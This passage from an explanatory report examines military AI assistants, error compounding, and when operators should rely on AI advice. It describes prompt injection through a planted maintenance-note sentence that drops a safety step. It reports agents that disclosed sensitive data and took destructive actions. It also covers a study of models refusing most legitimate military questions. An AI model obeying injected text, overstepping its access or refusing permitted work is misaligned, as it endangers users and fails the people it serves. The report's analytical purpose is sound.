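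Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated MATE's answers to five questions, using each of three language models. On a question about the weaknesses of a formation called Fighting Wing, every pilot gave every model 3 out of 5. Dantas infers that the retrieved text was at fault, since it was the same for all three models. The sample is tiny, but the inference is sensible. The pilots also gave the relevance of the retrieved material 3.67, one of their two lowest marks, compared with 5 for speed.

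The search can also find the right passage in the wrong edition of a manual. The Brazilian software clears its stored search results whenever someone uploads a new manual, but this doesn't help if no one uploads it. If the manufacturer has changed the starting procedure and the old manual is still in the library, the soldier gets an answer that matches the old manual but is out of date.

Next, the software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, up to 15 rules taken from users' earlier complaints, the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new question. The language model then generates an answer one token at a time, choosing each token as a likely continuation of everything before it. This procedure does not check facts. If the passage tells the soldier to tighten a fuel fitting but doesn't give the torque, the model may supply a plausible number because such instructions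 usually contain one. The output can also vary between runs. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot suggested additional kinds of military material to summarise when a conversation was repeated on another day.

The model receives the whole prompt as one run of text, so it has no dependable way to tell its operators' instructions from instructions inside a document. An enemy could add a sentence to a shared maintenance note telling the assistant to leave out a safety step. Caballero and Jenkins consider this attack, known as prompt injection, much more serious when a model has access to classified information. An honest user could do similar damage by accident. The Brazilian design adds comments on bad answers directly to later prompts as rules for the model to follow. In the example Dantas and colleagues give,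 a reviewer made a harmless request for numbered lists, but a mistaken correction about fuel would be added the same way.

Some assistants also use other software. According to *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026), AIAM connects to the Army's logistics system and fills in an inspection form that the soldier can edit. The soldier can therefore see the result before it takes effect. If the assistant could order parts without approval, one wrong digit might bring the wrong solenoid a week later. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes WarClaw, an agent from the American company EdgeRunner AI that searches databases, drafts briefings and works with programs such as Excel and Outlook. The article also cites experiments in which agents running on well-known models disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive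 actions on the computers they controlled. EdgeRunner says its own agents need the operator's permission for their choice of strategy, but the article does not include a test of that claim.

Finally, the soldier receives the answer, ideally with a link to the page it came from, and must decide whether to check it. Checking takes time because the soldier must open the page, confirm that it covers this generator and compare each step. For soldiers in combat who have no time to spare, the Army is developing a feature called Battleshort, which skips the assistant and sends the problem straight to a specialist.

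### What grounding fixes and what it leaves

Supplying the model with retrieved passages is called grounding. Without it, the model answers from its training, which may never have included the manual for the soldier's generator. Grounding also lets the model use a new edition of the manual the day someone uploads it, without retraining, and gives the soldier a source to check the answer against.

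But a real citation can still fail to support the claim beside it. Suppose the assistant answers "Replace the fuel solenoid" and links to page 212. That page is about the solenoid, but the model has left out the page's instruction to test the part first and replace it only if it fails. In other cases, the page might cover a different generator or support only the first half of the sentence. A program that checked only whether the cited page exists would pass all of these answers. Catching the errors requires comparing each claim with the cited text. Dantas and colleagues' system can trace an answer to its sources but can't yet establish that they support it, and they list an automatic check of that kind as future work.

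Grounding does not correct errors in the manual itself. Chmielewski credits human oversight with keeping AIAM "100 percent accurate", yet the same article says users' reports will help the Army find decades-old errors in its manuals. Both statements can be true only if "accurate" means faithful to the manual, and a soldier who follows a faithful answer may still be unable to start a generator. The article gives no measurement to support the 100 percent figure, and the earlier account of the unit test relies on positive feedback from soldiers. Collecting users' reports is still a very good idea, since a corrected manual helps every mechanic who uses it, with or without AI.

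### The Brazilian test of an offline assistant

Dantas and colleagues tested their assistant on a laptop with no internet connection. They gave a ten-question multiple-choice test to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, two officers and two enlisted personnel, each with at least four years' experience. The questions covered basic facts about radio waves and antennas from the manual that analysts use to identify radars and other electronic targets. The analysts, who could consult the manual, took 15 to 42 minutes, averaging 26.5. Three scored 10 and one scored 8.

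The researchers then ran three language models on the same test. In one mode the model had to justify each answer in a few lines, and in the other it gave only a letter. The number in each model's name is its rough size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | With justification | Letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 out of 10 in 20.3 minutes | 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes |
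| DeepSeek R1 14B | 8 out of 10 in 38.0 minutes | 8 out of 10 in 23.7 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 out of 10 in 7.4 minutes | 7 out of 10 in 0.5 minutes |

The assistant answered 8 of the ten questions correctly in 7.1 minutes. The paper's summary describes this as matching the human score, but 8 was the lowest of the four human scores, which averaged 9.5. The 7.1 minutes is also the time without justifications, and an analyst cannot audit answers produced that way. With justifications, the same model took 20.3 minutes, longer than the analyst who also scored 8. With only ten questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

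Llama answered two fewer questions correctly when it had to explain its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the explanation affects the text that follows, leading the model to choose the option that fits the faulty reasoning. This is plausible, but the two modes also used different randomness settings, and such a small difference could be chance.

No analyst used the assistant during the study, so the study produced no trust scores and no evidence that analysts work better with the tool. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand of the task at 6 out of 7. The researchers plan to repeat the task with the assistant and measure trust with a short questionnaire. So far, the study shows that an assistant running on a laptop can answer most basic questions about a specialised manual, and that three out of four trained analysts can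 answer all of them.

### Remote or local, general or military

An assistant such as GenAI.mil depends on large models that run on remote servers. Larger models generally work better, but the soldier needs a connection to use them and the question has to leave the device. Johansson and Riihonen found commercial cloud models useful for summarising and drafting in military work, but had severe concerns about access and security. An official in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* says computing power is almost unlimited at the strategic level but much scarcer at the front line.

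A smaller model on a laptop keeps working when the network fails. In the most ambitious public claim for such a model, EdgeRunner AI says that its own matches or beats GPT-5, then one of the best remote models, on most of the company's military tests. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes how the company took a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released for anyone to modify and trained it further on 1.6 million questions and answers about military subjects. Language models wrote these from military documents, and another language model removed the poor ones.

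All the results are the developer's own. The test questions are private, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them, and a language model did the marking. With both models at their medium reasoning setting, the company reports:

| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | Company's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie |
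| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | Tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | EdgeRunner better |

A "tie" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, which does not show that the models are equally good. With 142 questions, even 39 per cent more errors can be due to chance, so there could still be a real gap. At the high reasoning setting, EdgeRunner 20B did clearly worse on the medic test, making about 69 per cent more errors than GPT-5. A medic with a working connection would have done better with the remote model.

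The company doesn't publish the error rates, so "five per cent fewer errors" could mean a fall from 20 per cent to 19 or from 2 per cent to 1.9. Three of the four tests came from a version of the process that produced the training data, with officers checking the results. The company removed near-duplicates, but the style of the questions may still have favoured its model. EdgeRunner's worst result at the medium setting was on the cyber test, which a human expert wrote without AI. OpenAI has since released newer models, so parity with GPT-5 no longer means parity with the best remote model.

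The local model is still useful to a unit without a network, because it runs offline and answers infantry questions roughly as well as GPT-5. Speed depends on the machine. The original OpenAI model generated 262 tokens a second on a powerful desktop graphics card but 23 on a light laptop, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet.

Training a model on military material helps it with vocabulary. Aidan Doyle, an Army data engineer who works on the assistant CamoGPT, argues in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that a model made for the Army would recognise its acronyms much better and follow its doctrine. But the facts a model learns in training stop at one date, and training doesn't give the soldier a page to check. EdgeRunner's product therefore also grounds its answers in documents that it retrieves and links to. In August 2026 the company announced EdgeRunner-Camo, trained partly on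 data from CamoGPT, with error rates up to 37 per cent lower on six Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. That figure is the best of the six results, and the announcement doesn't give the other five.

Further training also barely reduced another inherited fault, the refusal of legitimate questions. Commercial developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a soldier's question about explosives can look like one. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's on 221 questions that Army veterans had written to be realistic and likely to trigger refusals. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 per cent of them, against 97.0 per cent for the OpenAI model it came from. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built from a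 different base, refused 33.8 per cent. Defense One's article cites this research for the claim that agents from the best-known models reject military commands about 98 per cent of the time. But 98.2 per cent was the highest rate for any single model, on questions chosen to provoke refusals, and the lowest rate among the public models was 25.8 per cent.

### How errors add up over many steps

Answering the generator question takes about seven steps, and an agent that also orders the part and books a mechanic would need more. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time for the overall chance to reach 99 per cent.

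Steps in a real assistant are often not independent, because one bad input can spoil several of them. For example, an outdated manual leads to an outdated passage, a faithful summary of that passage, a genuine citation to it and an order for a discontinued part. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the overall success rate is 95 per cent rather than 60. Failures are then rarer but harder to spot, because the steps are consistent with one another. A second model is a poor safeguard against such failures. If it receives the same defective passage, as all three models probably did in MATE's Fighting Wing question, it will tend to approve the same defective answer.

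Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, as may have happened with Llama's explanations. A step that works 95 per cent of the time on correct input may do much worse on input that already contains an error, so testing each step on clean data won't show how the assistant recovers from earlier mistakes. But if someone checks every step and corrects half of the errors, the success rate per step rises from 95 to 97.5 per cent, and the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from 60 to about 78 per cent.

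METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can get before a model becomes unreliable. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In January, METR (2026) put this figure at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and it later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A repair needs a much higher success rate than 50 per cent. If failures came at a constant rate during a task, the 320-minute horizon would fall to about 103 minutes for 80 per cent success and to less than five for 99 per cent. These two figures are calculated from that assumption, not measured by METR, and they are probably too high because models also fail some short tasks.

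The constant rate is only a rough assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, though difficulty does rise with length outside that range. The main reason not to apply the 320 minutes to generators is that the figure comes from software tasks, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that even within software, models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

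### What "89 per cent accurate" leaves out

One Army assistant checks whether a computer system meets the department's "zero trust" security rules, which require every user and device to prove its identity before it gets any data. One agent judges whether the system complies. If it doesn't, another agent identifies the gaps and explains how to close them, citing the relevant policies. The Army reported in *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) that in a pilot on its food management system, the review took about five minutes, compared with a week for a human expert, and the AI was 89 per cent accurate.

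The article doesn't explain what the 89 per cent is a percentage of. The rules contain 91 activities, which the team had matched to thousands of detailed controls. If the figure refers to activities, the tool got about ten of the 91 wrong, and it matters a great deal which ten. Suppose the food system complied with 81 activities and failed the other ten. A checker that answered "compliant" every time would be right on 81 out of 91, which is 89 per cent, and would find none of the security gaps. The Army's tool is very unlikely to be that bad, but the published figure can't rule it out. Separate figures for missed gaps and false alarms would settle the question.

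A false alarm wastes an engineer's time on something that already works, while a missed gap stays open because the agent that investigates gaps starts only when the other agent reports one. It is unclear whether the 89 per cent covers the advice on closing gaps. If each agent were independently right 89 per cent of the time, the tool would both find a real gap and explain it correctly only 79 per cent of the time.

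As with Wingman, the time saved depends on how much checking remains. If about ten of the 91 answers are wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to review them all.

One pilot on one system also can't show how accuracy varies between systems. Notre Dame researchers trained software to sort Navy maintenance logs by weapon subsystem, a simpler job than judging compliance. According to *Trusted AI*, their best method was right 96 per cent of the time on one subsystem and 57 per cent on another, depending on how distinctive the log entries were.

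## How to work out when an operator should follow the advice

Suppose the logistics officer believes that Route B is blocked, but the assistant reports that it is open. In the past, the assistant has been right about roads 90 per cent of the time, and she has been right 80 per cent of the time. If her trust is calibrated, she expects the assistant to be right 90 per cent of the time on average across all such questions. In this case, however, her own opinion is some evidence against its answer.

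### When the user and the assistant disagree

Call the assistant's accuracy *a* and the officer's accuracy *h*. The road is either open or blocked, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Assume also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more and no less likely. The chance that the assistant is right and the officer wrong is then *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is *h*(1 − *a*). The assistant's share of the disagreements is:

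P(assistant right, given disagreement) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, the assistant alone is right in 18 per cent of all cases and the officer alone in 8 per cent. They disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the assistant is right in about 69 per cent (18/26) of those.

The result is above one half whenever *a* is greater than *h*. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and she can't check, she should follow the more accurate party every time. If she followed the assistant in a random 69 per cent of disagreements, which may seem to reflect her trust fairly, she would be right in only about 57 per cent of them.

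People sometimes respond to some alarms and ignore others even when they would do at least as well by ignoring them all. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an imperfect quality alarm that they could not check. They earned two points for a right response and lost two for a wrong one. For 35 of the students, at least half of the alarms were false, so no strategy was better than ignoring every alarm. Of these 35, 16 ignored nearly all the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

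The relevant accuracy is accuracy on the question at hand. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explainable AI, notes that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the individual's accuracy relative to the automation's. If the officer drove down Route B an hour ago, her *h* for this question might be 0.98, and the assistant's chance of being right falls to 16 per cent. For a newcomer with an *h* of 0.6, it is 86 per cent, so the two should treat the same answer differently.

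### Errors from shared data

The independence assumption is doubtful here, because the officer and the assistant probably read the same road reports. Suppose their individual accuracies stay at 80 and 90 per cent, but out-of-date reports often mislead both, so that both are wrong in 8 per cent of cases instead of the 2 per cent that independence implies.

With shared data, the assistant alone is right in 12 per cent of cases and the officer alone in 2 per cent. They disagree less often than before, and when they do, the assistant is right 86 per cent of the time. Sharing data has strengthened the case for following the assistant in a disagreement, because the officer seldom knows anything the assistant doesn't.

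Sharing reports does harm when the officer and the assistant agree. An answer they agree on is wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent when their errors are independent. An officer who treats the assistant's agreement as a second opinion is partly counting the same report twice.

Independence also fails if she reads the assistant's answer before forming her own view. The formula needs a judgement that she made without it.

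### The costs of acting and not acting

So far all mistakes have counted the same. Consider an aid that warns a unit when an object in the sky looks like a hostile drone. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *M* the extra loss from ignoring a real drone. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *pM*. The unit should respond when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

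*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, and the unit should take cover even though most warnings may be false. *M* includes only losses that a response would prevent, so if taking cover would prevent half of the casualties, only that half counts.

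An operator should also reject advice that is probably right if following it would be too harmful when it is wrong. Suppose sending the convoy down a blocked Route B would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary detour. The officer should then use the route only if the chance that it is open exceeds 10/11, or 91 per cent. If half of such roads are open, and the assistant says this one is open while she thinks it is blocked, that chance is 69 per cent. She should therefore take the detour, even though the assistant is more accurate than she is.

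She could also call the engineers. If the detour would take an extra hour, there is a 69 per cent chance of wasting that hour, so the expected loss is about 41 minutes. A call that settles the question is worth making if it delays the convoy by less than that.

When checking is possible, people seem to apply their own thresholds for when it is worthwhile. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds and kept them from another task. When 90 per cent of alarms were right, the most common response was to accept the alarm unchecked. When 90 per cent were wrong, the students checked almost all of them, although ignoring an alarm carried the same 10 per cent risk of error as accepting one had before. Both errors counted the same in points, but the students were evidently more worried about missing a fault, which would be sensible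 in most military settings.

### Rare events and false alarms

To use the threshold, the unit needs to know *p*, which depends heavily on how common drones are. Suppose the aid catches 95 per cent of drones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects, and that 2 per cent of the objects it sees are drones. Out of 10,000 objects, 200 are drones, and the aid flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless objects. That makes 680 warnings, of which 190, or 28 per cent, are right.

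The share of warnings that are right is the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right, here 9,310 out of 9,320. Both change with the base rate, the share of objects that are drones, even if nobody touches the software:

| Share of objects that are drones | Warnings that are right | Silences that hide a drone | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
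| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 19,000 | 95% |
| 2% | 28% | 1 in 932 | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 1 in 77 | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 1 in 20 | 95% |

The headline accuracy is 95 per cent in every row, so the unit can't use it to decide whether to respond, or even to rank two aids. Like the security checker that always answered "compliant", an aid that never gave a warning could score well, reaching 98 per cent in the second row.

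*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) makes the same argument about cars. Because collisions are rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Experiments can hide this problem by making the event common. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products that participants inspected were faulty, and the better of two alarms was right 90 per cent of the times it sounded. If only 2 per cent of the products had been faulty, that figure would have been about 16 per cent.

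A warning that is right 28 per cent of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that a drone is present from 2 per cent to 28, far above the 5 per cent threshold. A second warning from a separate sensor with the same error rates would raise it to 88 per cent, provided that the two sensors' errors were independent. A second program analysing the same video would add much less. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) describes an algorithm for hospital alarms that compares readings across sensors to separate real emergencies from faulty signals.

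Base rates change the decision about Route B too. The figure of 69 per cent was based on half of such roads being open. If 90 per cent are open, the odds start at 9 to 1. The assistant's "open" multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9, and the officer's "blocked" divides them by *h*/(1 − *h*), which is 4. The odds that the road is open are then about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, so she should send the convoy. This calculation assumes that the assistant and the officer make independent errors, and that each judges open roads as accurately as blocked ones.

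Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier analyses that offer a simpler rule, which is that automation starts to help performance once it is 70 per cent reliable. He cautions that this figure is an average over very different studies and needs further study before anyone applies it to finding targets. The examples above give a stronger reason for caution, since a warning that is right 28 per cent of the time can be worth acting on, while an answer that is right 69 per cent of the time may not be.

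### Measuring appropriate reliance

These calculations describe what a user should do. To find out what users actually do, researchers usually have them answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines several measures for experiments of this kind:

- Agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice.
- Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the advised answer.
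- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the user switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the user did not switch.

Only the last two take account of whether the advice was right. To see why this matters, take 100 decisions with the earlier accuracies and independent errors. In 72 cases both parties are right at first, in 18 only the assistant is, in 8 only the officer is, and in 2 neither is. Four officers handle the 26 disagreements differently:

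| Officer | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Never switches | 74% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Switches in 12 of the 18 and 5 of the 8 | 91% | 65% | 67% | 38% | 87% |
| Switches in 15 of the 18 and 2 of the 8 | 91% | 65% | 83% | 75% | 93% |

The last two officers follow the assistant equally often, but one switches almost at random, while the other can usually tell good advice from bad and is the only one of the four who does better than the assistant would alone.

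A trust questionnaire could not replace these measures. Both of those officers might rate their trust at 5 out of 7, and the scores would not show which advice each had accepted. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In an experiment reported in *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), participants also came to trust an automated agent more as they gained experience with it, while giving less attention to the system it monitored. A unit that tracked only trust scores might mistake this for progress. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people rely on a tool.

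The two relative measures leave out every case in which the user and the assistant agreed from the start, so they miss errors that both make because they rely on the same data. They also treat all errors as equally serious. Both measures need a first decision made without the advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded one, but someone who asks a chat assistant about a road has usually not written down an answer beforehand.

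### Why a reliable aid's errors are harder to catch

Suppose an officer receives 50 answers a day and needs two minutes to check each one, or 100 minutes in all. If the assistant is 90 per cent accurate, checking every answer finds five errors a day, or one for every 20 minutes of checking. At 99 per cent accuracy, each error takes 200 minutes to find, and at 99.9 per cent it takes more than 33 hours. As the assistant becomes more accurate, the officer gains less from checking and gets less practice at recognising mistakes. If she then checks less, she is more likely to miss the few errors that remain.

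How quickly an operator gives up checking probably depends on how hard the checks are. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than it deserves. They found the bias in single tasks as well as when people juggled several, contrary to the prevailing view. The single tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem, and the automation's output was complicated to verify. They concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. A staff assistant can easily create such a task, because checking one sentence drawn from 40 reports may mean reading all 40. The evidence in the review was patchy, and few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without the aid.

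A later experiment also found the danger but did not support the explanation for it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous prescription. The students missed it 49 per cent of the time without alerts and 8 per cent of the time with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed it 78 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The students evidently took the lack of an alert to mean that a drug was safe. But neither more complex cases nor interruptions made the bias worse.

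Operators may pay less attention to automation when its reliability stays constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while automation monitored it for malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The constant level was low for some participants and high for others, so a long period without change may reduce attention, in addition to any effect of a good record.

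An initial run of correct advice could have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the fall.

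In the alarm experiment where students could check, they made the right final decision on 98 per cent of alarms when only a tenth of the alarms were true, but on 87 per cent when nine-tenths were. The students with the better alarm checked less and did slightly worse than if they had accepted every alarm. When Manzey and colleagues nearly doubled the time a check took, most students kept checking, but an extra task affected how they responded. Staff doing several jobs at once may therefore stop checking sooner than a trial with no other tasks would suggest.

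None of this is a reason to prefer a less reliable assistant. If the officer catches four of the five daily errors of a 90 per cent assistant, one gets through each day. If she checks nothing from a 99 per cent assistant, one gets through every two days. The 99 per cent assistant does more harm only if its remaining errors are, on average, more than twice as serious. This is possible because those errors may be concentrated in unusual conditions, such as when the river rises.

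### What the user would need to know in the field

Applying the rule takes six quantities. A unit could estimate all of them, but it will usually have good figures for only one or two:

| Quantity | Where a figure could come from | What a unit usually has |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's accuracy on this type of question, in today's conditions | Tests that report results by type of question | One average from other conditions, or nothing |
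| The user's own accuracy without the assistant | The same test questions, answered unaided | An impression |
| How often both are wrong together | Logs of both answers and of the truth | Nothing |
| The base rate | Recent observations and intelligence | A rough figure that the enemy can change overnight |
| The relative cost of the two mistakes | The commander's judgement | A view that nobody has written down |
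| The time a check takes | Practice | A fair estimate |

Users can easily overlook their own accuracy because they assume they know it. Monfort suggests that observers might not notice how an aid is changing their performance. Users also cannot be expected to work out a system's limits for themselves. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* identifies users' misunderstanding of what a system can do as a significant contributor to incidents of harm, and asks developers and vendors to communicate the system's limits clearly.

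A unit can still use the rule when figures are missing, by working backwards from the decision. Suppose the commander judges a missed drone to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With the aid described above, a warning is then worth acting on if more than about one object in 380 is a drone. The crew doesn't need to know whether the true share is 1 per cent or 3, since both are far above that threshold. If migrating birds cause the aid to flag 20 per cent of harmless objects instead of 5, the threshold rises to about one in 96, and a crew that has seen one drone in the last 200 objects should stop responding to unchecked warnings. To make that change, the crew has to know that birds confuse the aid, which it could not learn from an overall accuracy figure.

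## What experiments show about soldiers' reliance on AI advice

Few experiments have measured what soldiers do with AI advice, and the main American design was first used with civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then practised on five pictures with immediate feedback.

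Participants then identified aircraft in ten test pictures, with some of the aircraft's features hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

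### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. "Background" here combines a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and practical experience such as programming. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. By their explanation, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too readily, and experts know when to question it.

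The curve fits that account but doesn't establish it, because the rate of switching includes people who followed good advice to correct a mistake. A more useful result, in the study's appendix, covers people who did badly in practice and counts only switches from wrong to right on good advice and from right to wrong on bad advice. The share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased, so knowledge of AI may have helped these people choose which advice to take. However, few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

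The task was also hard for most people. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. A participant who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so frequent switching by this group is weak evidence of misplaced trust. People with perfect practice scores switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who got every practice picture wrong switched over 25 per cent of the time on AI advice.

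Participants switched most often for the human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but more often for the AI when they described it as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than a half-trained analyst.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

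The main result comes from the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), while members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Elsewhere the paper gives higher rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These come from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for age, sex, practice score and views of AI. It covers only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, 870 in all. The lower rates count the same kind of error as a share of all easy trials with AI advice. In about half of those trials the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow, and leaving them out roughly doubles both rates. The higher cadet rate is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often wrong advice would mislead a cadet.

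These figures probably understate the problem. Participants chose between two answers, so wrong advice could mislead only those who were right at first. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the public 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice misled cadets in about 10 per cent of the cases where it could have, and the public in about 35 per cent. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than the one reported in the paper.

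The difference between the groups is fairly well supported, but the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors. The regression, which adjusts for repeated answers from the same person, puts the rate between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent for cadets and between 15.0 and 21.3 per cent for the public.

### The reported algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from incorrect advice did not make them more likely to accept correct advice. The figures are probably much too high, and the conclusion may be wrong.

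The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But its totals of 516 and 1,592 almost exactly match the number of easy trials in which each group received any AI advice, so they appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If half of the advice was right, cadets received right advice in about 258 of their 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89 per cent of the 258 trials, although they had been right on 77 per cent of the practice pictures.

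A much likelier explanation is that most of the 229 were cases in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer. The paper's appendix has no breakdown that would confirm this. The practice scores do allow a rough estimate of how often participants rejected a correction that they needed:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
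| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (published, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easy trials with AI advice (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Rejected right advice after a wrong first answer (rough estimate) | 51% | 80% |

By these estimates, cadets handled both kinds of advice better than the public did. That would contradict the finding that the two groups were equally averse and support Kahn and colleagues' original hypothesis that cadets would be less averse. The estimates assume that practice scores carried over to the timed rounds and that exactly half of the advice was right, so they give reason to doubt the published figures but are too uncertain to replace them.

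These rejections are also hard to call algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is better than the alternative. The AI appears to have been right only half of the time, so its advice would have been worse than most cadets' own judgment. By the formula for disagreements, it would be right in only 23 per cent of its disagreements with a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time. Such a cadet would have done better by ignoring it completely than by always obeying it, though participants couldn't know this in advance.

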